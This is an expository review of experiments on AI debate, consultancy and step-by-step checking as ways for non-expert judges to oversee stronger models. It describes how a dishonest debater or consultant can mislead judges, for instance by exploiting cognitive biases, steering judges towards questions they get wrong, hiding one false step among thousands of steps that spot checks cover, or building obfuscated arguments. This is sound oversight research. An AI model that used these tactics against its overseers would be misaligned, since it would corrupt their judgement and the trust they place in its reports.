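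Because the consultant is wrong half the time, a judge who always agrees scores exactly 50%. Deferring this way could account for Bowman's MMLU result, but it is useless to a judge who has not read the story. Michael and colleagues present consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which a model has learned to persuade its raters whether or not it is right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same kind of interaction. An ordinary assistant is right much more than half the time, though, so a procedure that beats consultancy could still do worse than accepting a good assistant's answers. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) tried a version in which AI debaters and consultants chose their own side. The wrong answer still convinced AI judges less often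 in debate than in consultancy.

### Human and AI debaters

Michael and colleagues hid the whole story from the judge. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. On each turn a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could question both sides and decided when to stop. The study had no separate group of unaided judges, but in 91% of debates the judge's initial confidence in each answer was between 45% and 55%, which is close to guessing.

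With human debaters, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds and revealed 3.5% of the story, compared with 4.0 rounds and 5.8% for consultancies. The evidence for the difference in accuracy is fairly weak (p = 0.04), and the researchers added consultancy only partway through, when the mix of participants had changed. The difference remained barely significant after they adjusted for the skill of individual judges.

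Judges also reported how sure they were, and received a score of

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability they finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times they chose to continue. A judge who stopped immediately at 50% would score −1. The average was −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies. By this measure, people questioning a single expert did worse than if they had declared themselves ignorant at the start, although they picked the right answer three times out of four. The formula penalises confident mistakes heavily, and dishonest human consultants fooled their judges 40% of the time.

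In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge erred because they had not got the consultant to reveal the decisive passage. It is hard to ask for a passage without knowing that it exists, and a consultant who denies that there is any contrary evidence may be honest or hiding it. In a debate, the opponent has read the same story and wants the judge to see that passage.

Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 in place of the human experts and found no advantage for debate. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 often repeated quotations, and it was unconvincing when it argued for the wrong answer. Judges were right in 87% of those cases, compared with 74% when it argued for the right answer.

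In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues got much better AI debates from the newer GPT-4-Turbo. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second copy that had not seen the story chose the most convincing. Debates lasted three rounds, and software again verified the quotations. Twenty-one trained people made 953 judgements on 47 test questions. They were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies. People who saw only the question and the two answers scored 60% on a separate set of 24 questions. As the judge, GPT-4-Turbo scored 76% with debate, 54% with consultancy and 48% without help.

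| Experiment | Without arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish, one turn, 90 seconds with the story | 68%, or 73% with quotations | – | 72% |
| Parrish, two turns, up to five minutes with the story | 75% with quotations | – | 72% |
| Michael, human debaters, story hidden | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael, GPT-4 debaters, story hidden | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan, AI debaters and human judges, story hidden | 60% | 78% | 88% |
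| Khan, AI debaters and an AI judge, story hidden | 48% | 54% | 76% |

### What happens as the speakers become more persuasive

An overseer needs a method that will keep working as models improve, so Khan and colleagues tested debaters and consultants of varying skill. They measured skill by how often a speaker persuaded the judge, which an overseer could do even when nobody knows the correct answers. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, while more persuasive consultants led to less accurate ones.

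Khan and colleagues suggest that RLHF had already made the models good at arguing for correct answers, so optimising a consultant mainly improved its case for wrong ones. In debates, the same optimisation helped the side with the right answer more than the side with the wrong one. There is less evidence from human judges, but it is consistent with this pattern. In Khan's study, people judged less accurately when the debaters were weaker models. In Michael's experiment, replacing GPT-4 with skilled human debaters raised judges' accuracy from 78% to 84% in debate and lowered it from 80% to 74% in consultancy, although neither change is statistically significant by itself.

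The decline under consultancy also matters to lay users, because they mostly deal with a single speaker. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that when people had little confidence in their own answer, models were as persuasive arguing for a falsehood as for the truth. Falsehoods were less persuasive than the truth only when the person was already confident of the truth. Such confidence may protect people less as models become more persuasive.

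Debate may improve further. In 67% of the debates that Khan's judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly, and a better debater would make fewer such mistakes. But dishonest debaters would improve too. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters may have missed a winning dishonest strategy, and Khan and colleagues point out that their models had been through RLHF, which inclines them to honesty. Neither experiment shows what would happen with a model trained hard to win when arguing for the wrong answer.

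### Why the early debates did not help

Michael and colleagues offer several reasons why their result differed from Parrish's. Their debates had no fixed end, so a debater who lied always had to expect another reply. Their judges could ask questions, and they had to rely on the debate because they could not skim the story.

Later evidence only modestly supports the first two reasons. Khan's human judges were equally accurate whether they questioned the debaters or read a finished transcript, and Khan's AI judges did best after one or two rounds. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) likewise found no difference between one-turn and two-turn debates. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), however, an extra rebuttal helped more when the judge was weaker. Length probably matters most when a judge is about to make a mistake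 that the next reply would correct. Michael's judges had stopped after one round or immediately after changing their minds in a third of the debates they got wrong.

Quotations from the text seem to help judges more than the debaters' arguments do. Khan and colleagues found that their AI judge became less accurate when it saw only the arguments, because a debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. The judge was more accurate with only the quotations than with both. Human judges saw both, but 81% of the 16 who answered a survey said they relied mostly on the quotations.

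This makes Parrish's results look less like an exception. In both of those experiments, the main comparison group already had genuine quotations chosen by each side, so the researchers measured only what the arguments added, and they found no benefit. Michael and Khan instead compared a complete debate with consultancy, where only one side chooses what the judge sees. All four studies are compatible with the explanation that judges benefit from reliable evidence selected by two people or models with opposite interests, and that the accompanying arguments contribute little. This explanation remains tentative for human judges because the direct test of quotations without arguments used only an AI judge.

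Rebuttal may still help with difficult questions. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* compared debate with giving an AI judge a separate case for each answer, without rebuttals. On easy questions, the judge scored 73.5% with one consultant, 82.2% with the two separate cases and 82.5% with a debate. On hard questions, the figures were 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%. Hearing both sides accounted for almost all the benefit on easy questions, but on hard ones rebuttal added another 3.7 points.

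### What a hidden story can stand in for

Hiding an obscure science-fiction story from the judge is useful because the judge cannot answer from memory and has to rely on what the debaters provide, while the researchers still have a reliable answer key.

But these judges lacked only the text. Khan and colleagues used questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly, but fewer than half of hurried readers had. Most of the judges could have answered them too if they had been given half an hour with the story. They were like an overseer who has months of an AI agent's activity logs and could understand any page but cannot read them all. Two models with an incentive to point out the pages that matter could be very useful to that overseer.

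Someone considering laser eye surgery might read every relevant trial and still not know enough to decide. Suppose one adviser quotes a study's complication rate and software confirms that the quotation is genuine. The patient now knows that the sentence is in the study, but not whether the study was well designed or applies to eyes like theirs. Such doubts rarely arise with a story, because it is in plain English and whatever the narrator reports can usually be taken as true.

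Some knowledge may not be quotable. Michael and colleagues mention expert intuition built up from many examples, which no short passage could convey, and Khan and colleagues make a similar point about what a model has absorbed in training. Even with the stories, in 26% of the debates that Khan's judges got wrong, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations. Khan and colleagues expect that debates in other fields will need different kinds of checkable evidence, such as experimental data in physics.

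Kenton and colleagues found that debate helped AI judges more reliably when a text was hidden from them than when there was no hidden text. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) did not use hidden texts, arguing that access to information is only one way a model can surpass its judge. They had a strong model debate little-known scientific and technological developments in front of people with no expertise in them, many of whom started with a false belief.

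## Debates before judges with mistaken beliefs and ordinary biases

People have no opinion about an obscure story they have never read, but they do have opinions about vaccines, nuclear power and their own health, and some of those opinions are wrong. A judge who already agrees with one debater may not give the other a fair hearing, and a debater that can exploit common errors of judgement may win without being right.

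### What a debate does to a wrong opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific articles, such as the claim that home-made cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. The participants were 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, selected from 650 candidates. In each session, a participant said whether a claim was true and how sure they were, then spent three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or a single GPT-4o consultant, which argued for a side picked at random. Participants could question the models, which had relevant sources to cite. There were 448 sessions of each kind. Participants' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

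Carro and colleagues chose little-known developments, including supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules. Their five experiments had 507 participants, each of whom saw only one debate or consultancy. Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. They then chose between two specific statements, one saying that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and held back an existing market, and the other that the government merely paid for research and gave up. Someone who thinks such aircraft never existed will naturally prefer the second. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for the specific statements over three rounds, and the participant chose again.

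| Judges' accuracy, before and after | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman, mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Rahman, sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Carro, right general belief | 61.7% → 70.2% | 60.4% → 58.3% |
| Carro, wrong general belief | 20.0% → 44.4% | 37.5% → 34.4% |
| Carro, everyone | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

After the sessions, the gap between debate and consultancy was 15.2 points for Rahman's mainstream judges and 4.7 points for the sceptics, though the sceptics' gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2). But the sceptics were almost as accurate as the mainstream group before the sessions. Their general attitude to COVID-19 was a poor predictor of whether they would be right about a particular claim, so the comparison is a weak test of how debate affects mistaken beliefs.

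Carro's groups differed much more. People with the wrong general belief were right about the specific statement only 20% of the time before the debate and 44.4% afterwards, which is still worse than tossing a coin. That group's change is not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, but the change for all 92 people who judged these debates is (p = .028).

That overall gain makes debate look somewhat better than it was, because the debate group happened to start ten points below the consultancy group. Guessing at random on a two-option question would have raised the debate group's score from 41.3% to about 50%, and its final score of 57.6%, from 92 people, is not clearly better than guessing.

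The changes in people's answers are stronger evidence. After hearing two advisers debate, 19 of the 54 people who had been wrong switched to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who had been right switched to the wrong one. After consultancy, where people heard only one adviser, they switched about equally often whether they had been wrong (16 of 39) or right (18 of 41).

Rahman and colleagues found a similar difference among mainstream judges, who switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. When a consultant contradicted them, judges gave way 75% of the time if they were wrong and 51% of the time if they were right. This looks more like deference than resistance, though Rahman and colleagues suggest that judges often resist a consultant who disagrees with them.

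To test whether a corrected belief also helps with other questions, Carro and colleagues had 89 people read a debate and then answer a different question on the same subject. After the debate about American policy, the new question might be whether a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. These participants scored 50.6% on the question they answered before the debate and 58.4% on the new one. Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit transfers, partly because 58.4% is so close to the 57.6% scored by people who answered the debated question.

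The data do not support that conclusion. The score was not significantly better than chance (p = 1.0 after correction), and its plausible range was 49% to 67%. Two small groups with similar scores may still differ a good deal, and here the difference could be as large as about 14 points in either direction.

The rules also made the false side's job harder by requiring it to keep its case consistent with the general falsehood. It might have to claim that supersonic passenger aircraft had never worked, even though its opponent could cite Concorde. A debater free to choose its own falsehood could pick one that is harder to refute. Carro and colleagues accept that their results concern average debates, not the worst ones a dishonest debater could produce.

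### AI judges

The same debates helped AI judges much less. Without any special instructions, these models could already answer most of the questions correctly. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a decline just short of statistical significance, and that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. Three other models from OpenAI and Google showed no significant change.

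To imitate people with opinions, Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold the right or the wrong general belief. Debate then moved Claude Sonnet 4 slightly further toward whichever belief it had been assigned, although these shifts were small enough to be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50% to 60%. These results are hard to interpret because the instructions told a model both to answer from its assigned viewpoint and to change its mind if given strong reasons. A model that kept its view may have done so only because it was told to answer from that viewpoint.

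Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when it has to change an existing belief. That would fit Kenton's results with hidden texts. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which is about code and logic problems, describes a similar pattern across earlier work. But debate can still help when the judge is weak. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, training with a deliberately weakened AI judge and one extra rebuttal produced nearly the same accuracy as training with the normal judge and no extra rebuttal.

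Although the human judges improved more, they were still far less accurate than GPT-5.2, whose training data probably included many of the facts. On COVID-19 claims, Rahman and colleagues found that an ordinary AI judge scored 69.8% after debates, about the same as people, while AI judges imitating particular people scored 78.5%. Knowledge from training would not help an overseer on questions that neither people nor the judging model can answer.

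### Wording that exploits a bias

None of these debaters had instructions to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, studied debates in which one debater did. Each of their 369 participants judged one debate about a detective mystery without reading the story. One model accused the real culprit, and the other accused an innocent person whom many readers had suspected.

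The researchers produced four ordinary debates and 64 in which they altered one side's case to exploit a known bias. The four biases were giving too much weight to what one hears first, mistaking length for quality, being impressed by technical language, and overlooking faulty reasoning. The altered case supported the true accusation in half of the 64 debates and the false one in the other half.

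Judges chose the first speaker 66.9% of the time when that speaker's case was altered, and 49.7% of the time when the second speaker's was. Half of that gap is the study's main result, an average shift of 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. The estimates for individual biases ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but with only about 75 judges for each bias, none was statistically significant by itself, so the study cannot show which biases matter most.

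The estimate applies only to altered debates that had moved at least one of six AI judges towards the altered side and none away from it, because Liu and colleagues discarded the rest. Of the 72 people who judged the ordinary debates, 70.8% chose the first speaker, slightly more than when the first speaker's case had been altered to win. With so few judges, this may be chance, but it means that the clearest evidence of an effect comes from debates in which the second speaker's case was altered.

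Judges learned little from any of these debates. About 52% of all verdicts were right, and the share was much the same for the ordinary debates. The altered wording helped the correct side as often as the wrong one, so it did not lower that figure. In real training, two debaters rewarded for winning might both adopt any wording that sways the judge. Liu and colleagues altered only one side at a time, so they could not tell whether the two advantages would cancel out or the side with the weaker case would gain more.

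Judges were also poor at noticing the alterations. After giving their verdicts, 55% of those who had read an altered debate reported a biased argument, compared with 49% of those who had read an unaltered one. Only 30% of those who had read an altered debate identified the altered side. They had chosen that side less often than the rest of the group (48% against 63%), which may mean that recognising the bias protected them. But they were asked about bias after reaching a verdict, and people may be readier to find bias in a speaker they have already rejected.

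People who identified the altered side were no more accurate, since a slanted argument can still support the truth. Those who said they were familiar with the bias in their debate followed the altered side as often as those who were not. Teaching lay users or overseers the names of common biases would therefore probably do little to help them.

Liu and colleagues report an even larger effect of speaking order. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, each mystery always had the same order, so the two figures come from different pairs of stories. The stories differed greatly in difficulty. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 29% on one story to 72% on another. To separate the effect of order from that of difficulty, researchers would have to run every story in both orders, as Carro and colleagues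 did with their debates.

Judges who based their verdict mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for other judges who gave reasons. This fits the earlier finding that quotations helped judges more than arguments did, but most of the difference came from a mystery about a stolen necklace, in which judges who relied on marks in the carpet did far better than those who considered who had the opportunity to steal it. In the easiest story, judges who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest.

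### When a judge's confidence means something

An overseer who cannot check a verdict might ask how confident the judge is. The two 2026 studies with human judges seem to conflict on whether this would help. Carro and colleagues combined judges from several of their experiments and found that 61.3% were right overall, compared with 74.0% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 and 75.0% of those who rated it at 85 or more. Only 27.6% of the judges were in the 85-or-more group. In the detective debates, by contrast, 107 people chose one of the top two points on a seven-point confidence scale, and fewer than half of them were right.

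The most likely explanation is that confidence can distinguish good verdicts from bad ones only if some judges have a sound basis for their opinion. The detective judges as a group did no better than guessing, and nobody could know beforehand who had stolen a fictional necklace. Carro's participants judged facts about the real world, and some had probably heard of Concorde.

The altered wording may have made matters worse by both misleading and reassuring people. Each extra point of confidence was associated with 19% higher odds of having chosen the altered side, but this result was only just significant (p = .048). Neither study tested these explanations directly.

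Rahman and colleagues assessed judges' confidence with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a judge gives an answer and the truth, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. After consultancies, in which they heard one adviser, judges scored 0.335, worse than if they had always said 50%. Michael's judges had also done worse than that when they questioned a single human expert. After debates, judges scored 0.231, slightly better than always saying 50%, but they too were overconfident, especially when they were more than 80% sure.

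Consultancy also raised the average confidence of Carro's participants from 57 to 73 out of 100, while their accuracy fell slightly. A lay user who feels surer after a long talk with one chatbot should therefore not treat that feeling as evidence of being right. Confidence may be a better guide to accuracy after a debate, but an overseer would first need to test this on similar questions with known answers. The overseer would need to repeat the test as debaters learned to win, because they might learn to make judges confident in wrong answers.

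### Errors that debaters can aim for

Geoffrey Irving, who had led the original work on debate, returned to human error in 2025 in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). If a judge sometimes makes random errors on the small questions that a debate leaves them, the overseer can ask again or ask several people. Neither removes a systematic error, which people make every time, so the debate has to reach its conclusion through other questions.

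Irving considers the case in which people answer all but a small fraction ε of questions correctly, but nobody knows which answers are wrong. Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Under the proposed rule, Bob may overwrite the human's answers to any questions he chooses, up to a fraction ε of the total. If both play perfectly, Alice wins only when her claim has an argument that survives any set of errors of that size, so her victory cannot be due to the human's unknown mistakes. However, a true claim will lose if every argument for it depends on a few crucial answers.

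The weak point is measuring human error as a share "of the total" questions. Suppose people are wrong about 1% of the questions they normally meet. Debaters trained against a human judge will not ask a normal mixture of questions. They may steer the discussion towards strange ones that nearly all fall within that 1%, and the judge would then be wrong almost every time. Developers can see which questions trained debaters produce, but must still assume that people answer most of those correctly.

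A commenter on the post objected that no experiment can measure ε where nobody knows the right answers. Someone who replied suggested comparing people's answers with those of larger, more expert teams that have more time. They also suggested raising ε until the system stops making progress, then lowering it a little. They conceded that this second method, which would set the safety margin by how much usefulness developers are willing to give up, is not ideal.

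### Whether a jury helps

Researchers call it judge hacking when a model wins a judge's approval by exploiting the judge's errors instead of being right. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and two co-authors argued in a 2026 paper that juries with varied members may reduce the risk. An argument that exploits one person's blind spot may fail with someone who does not share it.

If three people judge independently and each is right with probability p, their majority is right with probability

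p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If three jurors judge independently and each is right with probability p = 0.6, their majority is right 64.8% of the time, which is better than a single juror, but at p = 0.4 it is right only 35.2% of the time, which is worse. Adding more independent jurors makes the majority more accurate in the first case and less accurate in the second. Adding jurors who all make the same mistake changes nothing, as with Goldman's blind followers.

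Carro and colleagues had 216 people each judge a debate alone, then sorted them into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate and calculated each group's majority answer from their individual judgments. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When answers were weighted by confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. The gain after the debate was significant under both methods (p = .028), and 65.3% was the highest score for human judges in the study.

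Most of that success came from the debate and from majority voting. Across the three experiments that supplied the jurors, 58.6% of people were right after reading a debate. The formula predicts that a majority of three such people would be right 62.8% of the time, and simple majorities were right in 45 of 72 groups, or 62.5%. Weighting votes by confidence raised this to 47 groups. Given Liu's results, even this small benefit seems unsafe to rely on, because the judges whom a manipulative debater has misled may be the most confident.

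These groups were not chosen for variety either, and shared mistakes remained a serious problem. After the debate, 86.1% of the weighted verdicts were right in groups where most members had started with the right general belief, compared with 44.4% in groups where most had started with the wrong one.

Discussion did not clearly improve people's accuracy. The Alignment Project, an international fund for AI safety research, lists among its open questions whether raters would do better if they talked before rating. In small groups with a neutral coordinator, 127 of Carro's participants discussed the debate they had read. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another experiment, people discussed the question with two AI models that argued for opposite sides. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be due to chance, and their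 confidence rose by five points.

Only the AI jury experiments directly tested the effect of variety among judges. In each panel, Carro and colleagues gave some judges the right general belief and the others the wrong one. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell slightly with discussion, from 50.9% to 48.1%, though this may be chance. In panels of seven that mixed models from three companies, with different invented personal backgrounds, it rose from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = .006).

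Judges in the minority were also more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one in mixed panels (27.8% of the time versus 11.1%), while the reverse was true in panels of identical models (8.6% versus 16.5%). Requiring three identical models to agree made them less accurate, and enlarging panels from three judges to seven produced no significant gain under any of the procedures.

This supports choosing jurors who differ over simply adding more. But jurors in the mixed panels differed in both their models and their invented backgrounds, so either could be responsible. Carro and colleagues also did not test voting without discussion in these panels, and their debaters were not trying to exploit the jurors' mistakes. A debater that could learn which errors most members of a varied jury share could target those errors.

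## Checking an argument one step at a time

Every juror in Carro's experiments judged a whole debate. Another approach gives each ordinary judge one piece of an argument, small enough to judge without knowing the subject. Stuhlmüller called this factored evaluation and proposed it as a way to reward experts when the asker can't check their results or reasoning.

Someone who cannot answer a question may still be able to answer smaller ones that bear on it. For example, a patient cannot tell whether laser eye surgery is a good idea, but if two advisers disagree about which risks the latest clinical trial mentions, the patient can open the trial and see who is right. The asker keeps breaking the large question into smaller ones until they are this easy to check, then uses the answers to settle the larger ones.

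Stuhlmüller's example was Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of ice mixed with wood pulp. A judge who has not read the encyclopedia article about it has to decide whether the plan could have worked. One expert says it had fundamental flaws, and the other says it would have worked if military commanders had not opposed it. Both answers sound plausible, so the judge asks for arguments and learns that the television programme *MythBusters* built a boat from the same material. The judge then asks how strong that argument is, whether anything refutes it, and whether the presenters doubted that the method would work at full size. Each expert replies to the last question with a quotation from the article. Anybody can see which quotation answers it, because one is about the material being bulletproof, while the other reports that the presenters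 built a small boat but doubted that anyone could build an aircraft carrier.

### Ought's experiments

Ought tried step-by-step checking in 2019 with questions about reviews of music albums. The judge could read at most 650 characters and ask up to six questions of two experts, one honest and one trying to mislead. For each question, a new judge had to choose between the experts' two answers in the same way, and this continued until a judge could decide without asking more questions. The experts could not fake quotations.

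After several months, Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably. The trees of questions grew far too large. One ran for more than two months and took 195 assignments by 22 people without reaching an answer. Participants also made careless mistakes, any of which might let the dishonest expert win. Ought had hoped that players would discover good ways of asking questions as they tried to win, but many of their tactics suited only that game.

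In 2020, William Saunders and colleagues at Ought ran a simpler version in which experts wrote out the whole argument beforehand. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that they were either at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and each subclaim with quotations. A different expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

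Each judge saw only one step. Some judges saw the subclaims and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw the quotations for one subclaim and estimated how likely that subclaim was. At least four people judged each step. The researchers accepted a claim only if all its steps passed.

The experiment covered 24 true claims and 25 false ones. People who saw a claim without an argument did no better than guessing. When people judged full arguments of about four steps each, the researchers accepted 10 of the true claims and only one of the false ones under the most favourable settings. An accepted claim was therefore very likely to be true, but the method rejected more than half of the true claims. Requiring every step to pass has this effect even when judges are fairly good. If they pass each sound step 81% of the time, independently of the others, a true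 claim whose argument has about four steps is accepted only about 42% of the time, the same rate as in the experiment.

Even this result depended on settings that the researchers chose after seeing the data. Under those settings, a step passed if roughly the most sceptical of its judges gave it a probability above 23%. A more ordinary rule required a probability above 50% from the judge a quarter of the way up from the most sceptical. Under that rule, only 60% of the accepted claims were true, compared with 49% of all claims. People disagreed widely about the same step, and they tended to believe what they read, including most of the claims the experts had invented.

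Splitting arguments into subclaims caused some of the errors. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited to see the film spread, but the excitement was about its artistic treatment of history. Judges missed that the conclusion did not follow from the subclaims, and the rebutting expert could not point this out, because no quotation can show that something is missing. In another case, a review called a film's activists "kids" and "brats", which made it sound as if they were at school. The evidence that they were older was scattered through the review, and no short quotation could convey it.

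Saunders and colleagues proposed larger trees with simpler steps, and rebuttals that include explanations. Simpler steps should reduce mistakes per step, but larger trees give a true claim more chances to fail.

### The arithmetic of spot checks

Ought's judges could cover every step because the arguments were tiny. An AI system's report on a drug or a piece of software might have thousands of steps, and an overseer may have time for only a random sample. If a fraction f of the steps are wrong and the checker never makes a mistake, the chance that n random checks find at least one wrong step is

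1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 5% of the steps are wrong, 59 checks find an error about 95% of the time. If only one step in 1,000 is wrong but the conclusion depends on it, the same 59 checks find it about 6% of the time. Raising that to 95% would take about 3,000 checks. Spot checks therefore work well when carelessness has left many errors, but they are unlikely to catch an author who needs only one false step and can choose where to put it.

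The checker's own mistakes make the problem worse. If the checker wrongly fails a sound step 1% of the time, a completely correct report passes all 59 checks only 55% of the time, and it would almost never pass 3,000.

An overseer could ask a second person to check every step that the first rejects, and reject the report only if both agree that a step is wrong. If their mistakes are independent, a correct report now passes all 59 checks 99% of the time. The second check also lets some real errors through. If each person recognises a wrong step 90% of the time, the chance of catching the report in which 5% of steps are wrong falls from 93% to 91%. That small loss is worth accepting, but the benefit depends on the two people making different mistakes, and a technical sentence that misleads one layperson will probably mislead the next.

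### Error bounds for a fallible checker

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc turned this trade-off into theorems in September 2026, in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. They consider a person who questions a language model about one fixed claim and carries out a check after each answer. A failed check ends the review with a rejection. Each passed check adds to a running score, which starts at 1 and is divided each time by

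1 − c(1 − q),

where c is the lowest probability that the person does the check correctly and q is the highest probability that a false claim passes a check done correctly. The person accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the largest tolerable chance of accepting a falsehood. With a perfect checker, errors in 5% of the steps and δ set at 5%, the score passes the required 20 on the 59th check, in line with the calculation above.

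The theorem on false claims guarantees that the person will accept a false claim with probability at most δ, whatever the model answers and even if it adapts to earlier questions. The theorem on true claims gives a minimum chance of acceptance, provided the person has time for enough checks. That minimum is the probability that the model answers adequately and the person then checks correctly, multiplied across all the rounds needed. Each extra check therefore makes the person less likely to accept a false claim, but can also lead the person to reject a true one.

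Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a conference schedule that a model says has no conflicts. The organiser can list everything the schedule must satisfy, for example that a speaker's talk does not overlap with their panel, and check items from the list at random. If the list has 100 items and the organiser does 90% of checks correctly, keeping the chance of accepting a flawed schedule to 5% takes more than 300 passed checks. Going through the whole list twice takes only 200 checks and, on the same assumptions, misses a conflict at most 1% of the time. Random checking is useful when nobody can get through the whole list even once. With either method, the theorem gives almost no assurance that a sound schedule will pass, because 0.9 multiplied by itself hundreds of times is practically zero.

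Splitting a task can still help when the whole is hard to check. In another example, a person has to verify the product of two matrices (grids of numbers). Redoing the multiplication would expose any error, but people make mistakes in long calculations. Using five short random tests instead lowers the bound on false acceptance from 6.2% to 3.3%, although each test alone would miss a wrong product up to half the time. These figures depend on assumptions about how tiring each task is. If redoing the multiplication is only half as demanding as Zhang and colleagues assume, that method also meets their targets.

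No people took part in the research, so nobody knows what values of c are realistic. Measuring an average success rate in an experiment would not be enough, because the theorems need a value that holds even when a model presents accurate evidence in a deliberately confusing way. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one language model questioned another, but without the prescribed checks or the scoring rule. Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 accepted 6% of the wrong answers that the larger Sonnet 4.6 was instructed to defend, and 9% when Sonnet was also told that it faced a smaller model. On a harder set of questions, where Sonnet was not trying to deceive, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers and 25% of its right ones.

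### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Debate was supposed to make random checking unnecessary, because an opponent who knows where the flaw is can show it to the judge. In the debate about counting prime numbers, Bob always knew which half of the range Alice had miscounted. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano found in 2020 that real opponents often lack this knowledge. Their debaters argued about physics problems before judges who had passed a test of careful reasoning but knew little physics. The debater with the wrong answer could often make a long argument that both debaters knew had a false conclusion, but neither could find the false step. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument.

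The defender of a false claim can construct an argument whose mistake is hard to find. Suppose the claim is F. The defender picks a statement A that nobody present can settle, and asserts both A and "if A, then F". The first assertion is wrong if A is false, and the second is wrong if A is true, so the opponent knows that one of them is wrong but can only guess which. A slightly more elaborate version lets the defender split both assertions repeatedly without adding any further mistakes. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, exactly one of which is false, and 59 random checks have about a 6% chance of finding it.

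A judge could refuse to believe any long argument whose parts the debaters cannot settle. That would defeat obfuscated arguments, but it would also exclude many honest ones. An expert may have excellent reasons for a conclusion and still need hundreds of steps to justify it to a layperson. The dishonest debater can then claim that there must be a mistake somewhere in those steps, just as the honest debater does when facing an obfuscated argument.

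*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or right, and the debate continues with that subclaim. In every round, the judge checks whether Bob's new probabilities fit his earlier ones. At the end, the judge rules on a claim small enough to judge directly. Alice gains when Bob is wrong in the direction she named and loses when he is not. The stakes more than double each round, so showing that Bob is wrong in a late round outweighs the results of all earlier rounds combined.

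Bob can respond to the obfuscated argument above by saying that A and "if A, then F" are each about 50% likely. Alice does not know which is false either, so she cannot predict whether each estimate is too high or too low, and she does no better than chance when she bets against him. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice cannot beat on average, with effort comparable to hers, so a dishonest Alice gains almost nothing.

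An honest Alice is sure to win only if her argument is stable, meaning that the truth of the main claim does not depend on small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims. In *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen and Irving give the example of an argument in which someone who believes each subclaim with 90% probability should believe the conclusion with about 95%. Several separate lines of evidence for one conclusion can have this property, but a chain of 100 steps that must all be right does not. If each step is 99% likely to be right, independently of the others, the whole chain has only a 37% chance of being sound. The protocol rejects unstable arguments because it cannot tell the honest ones from the dishonest ones.

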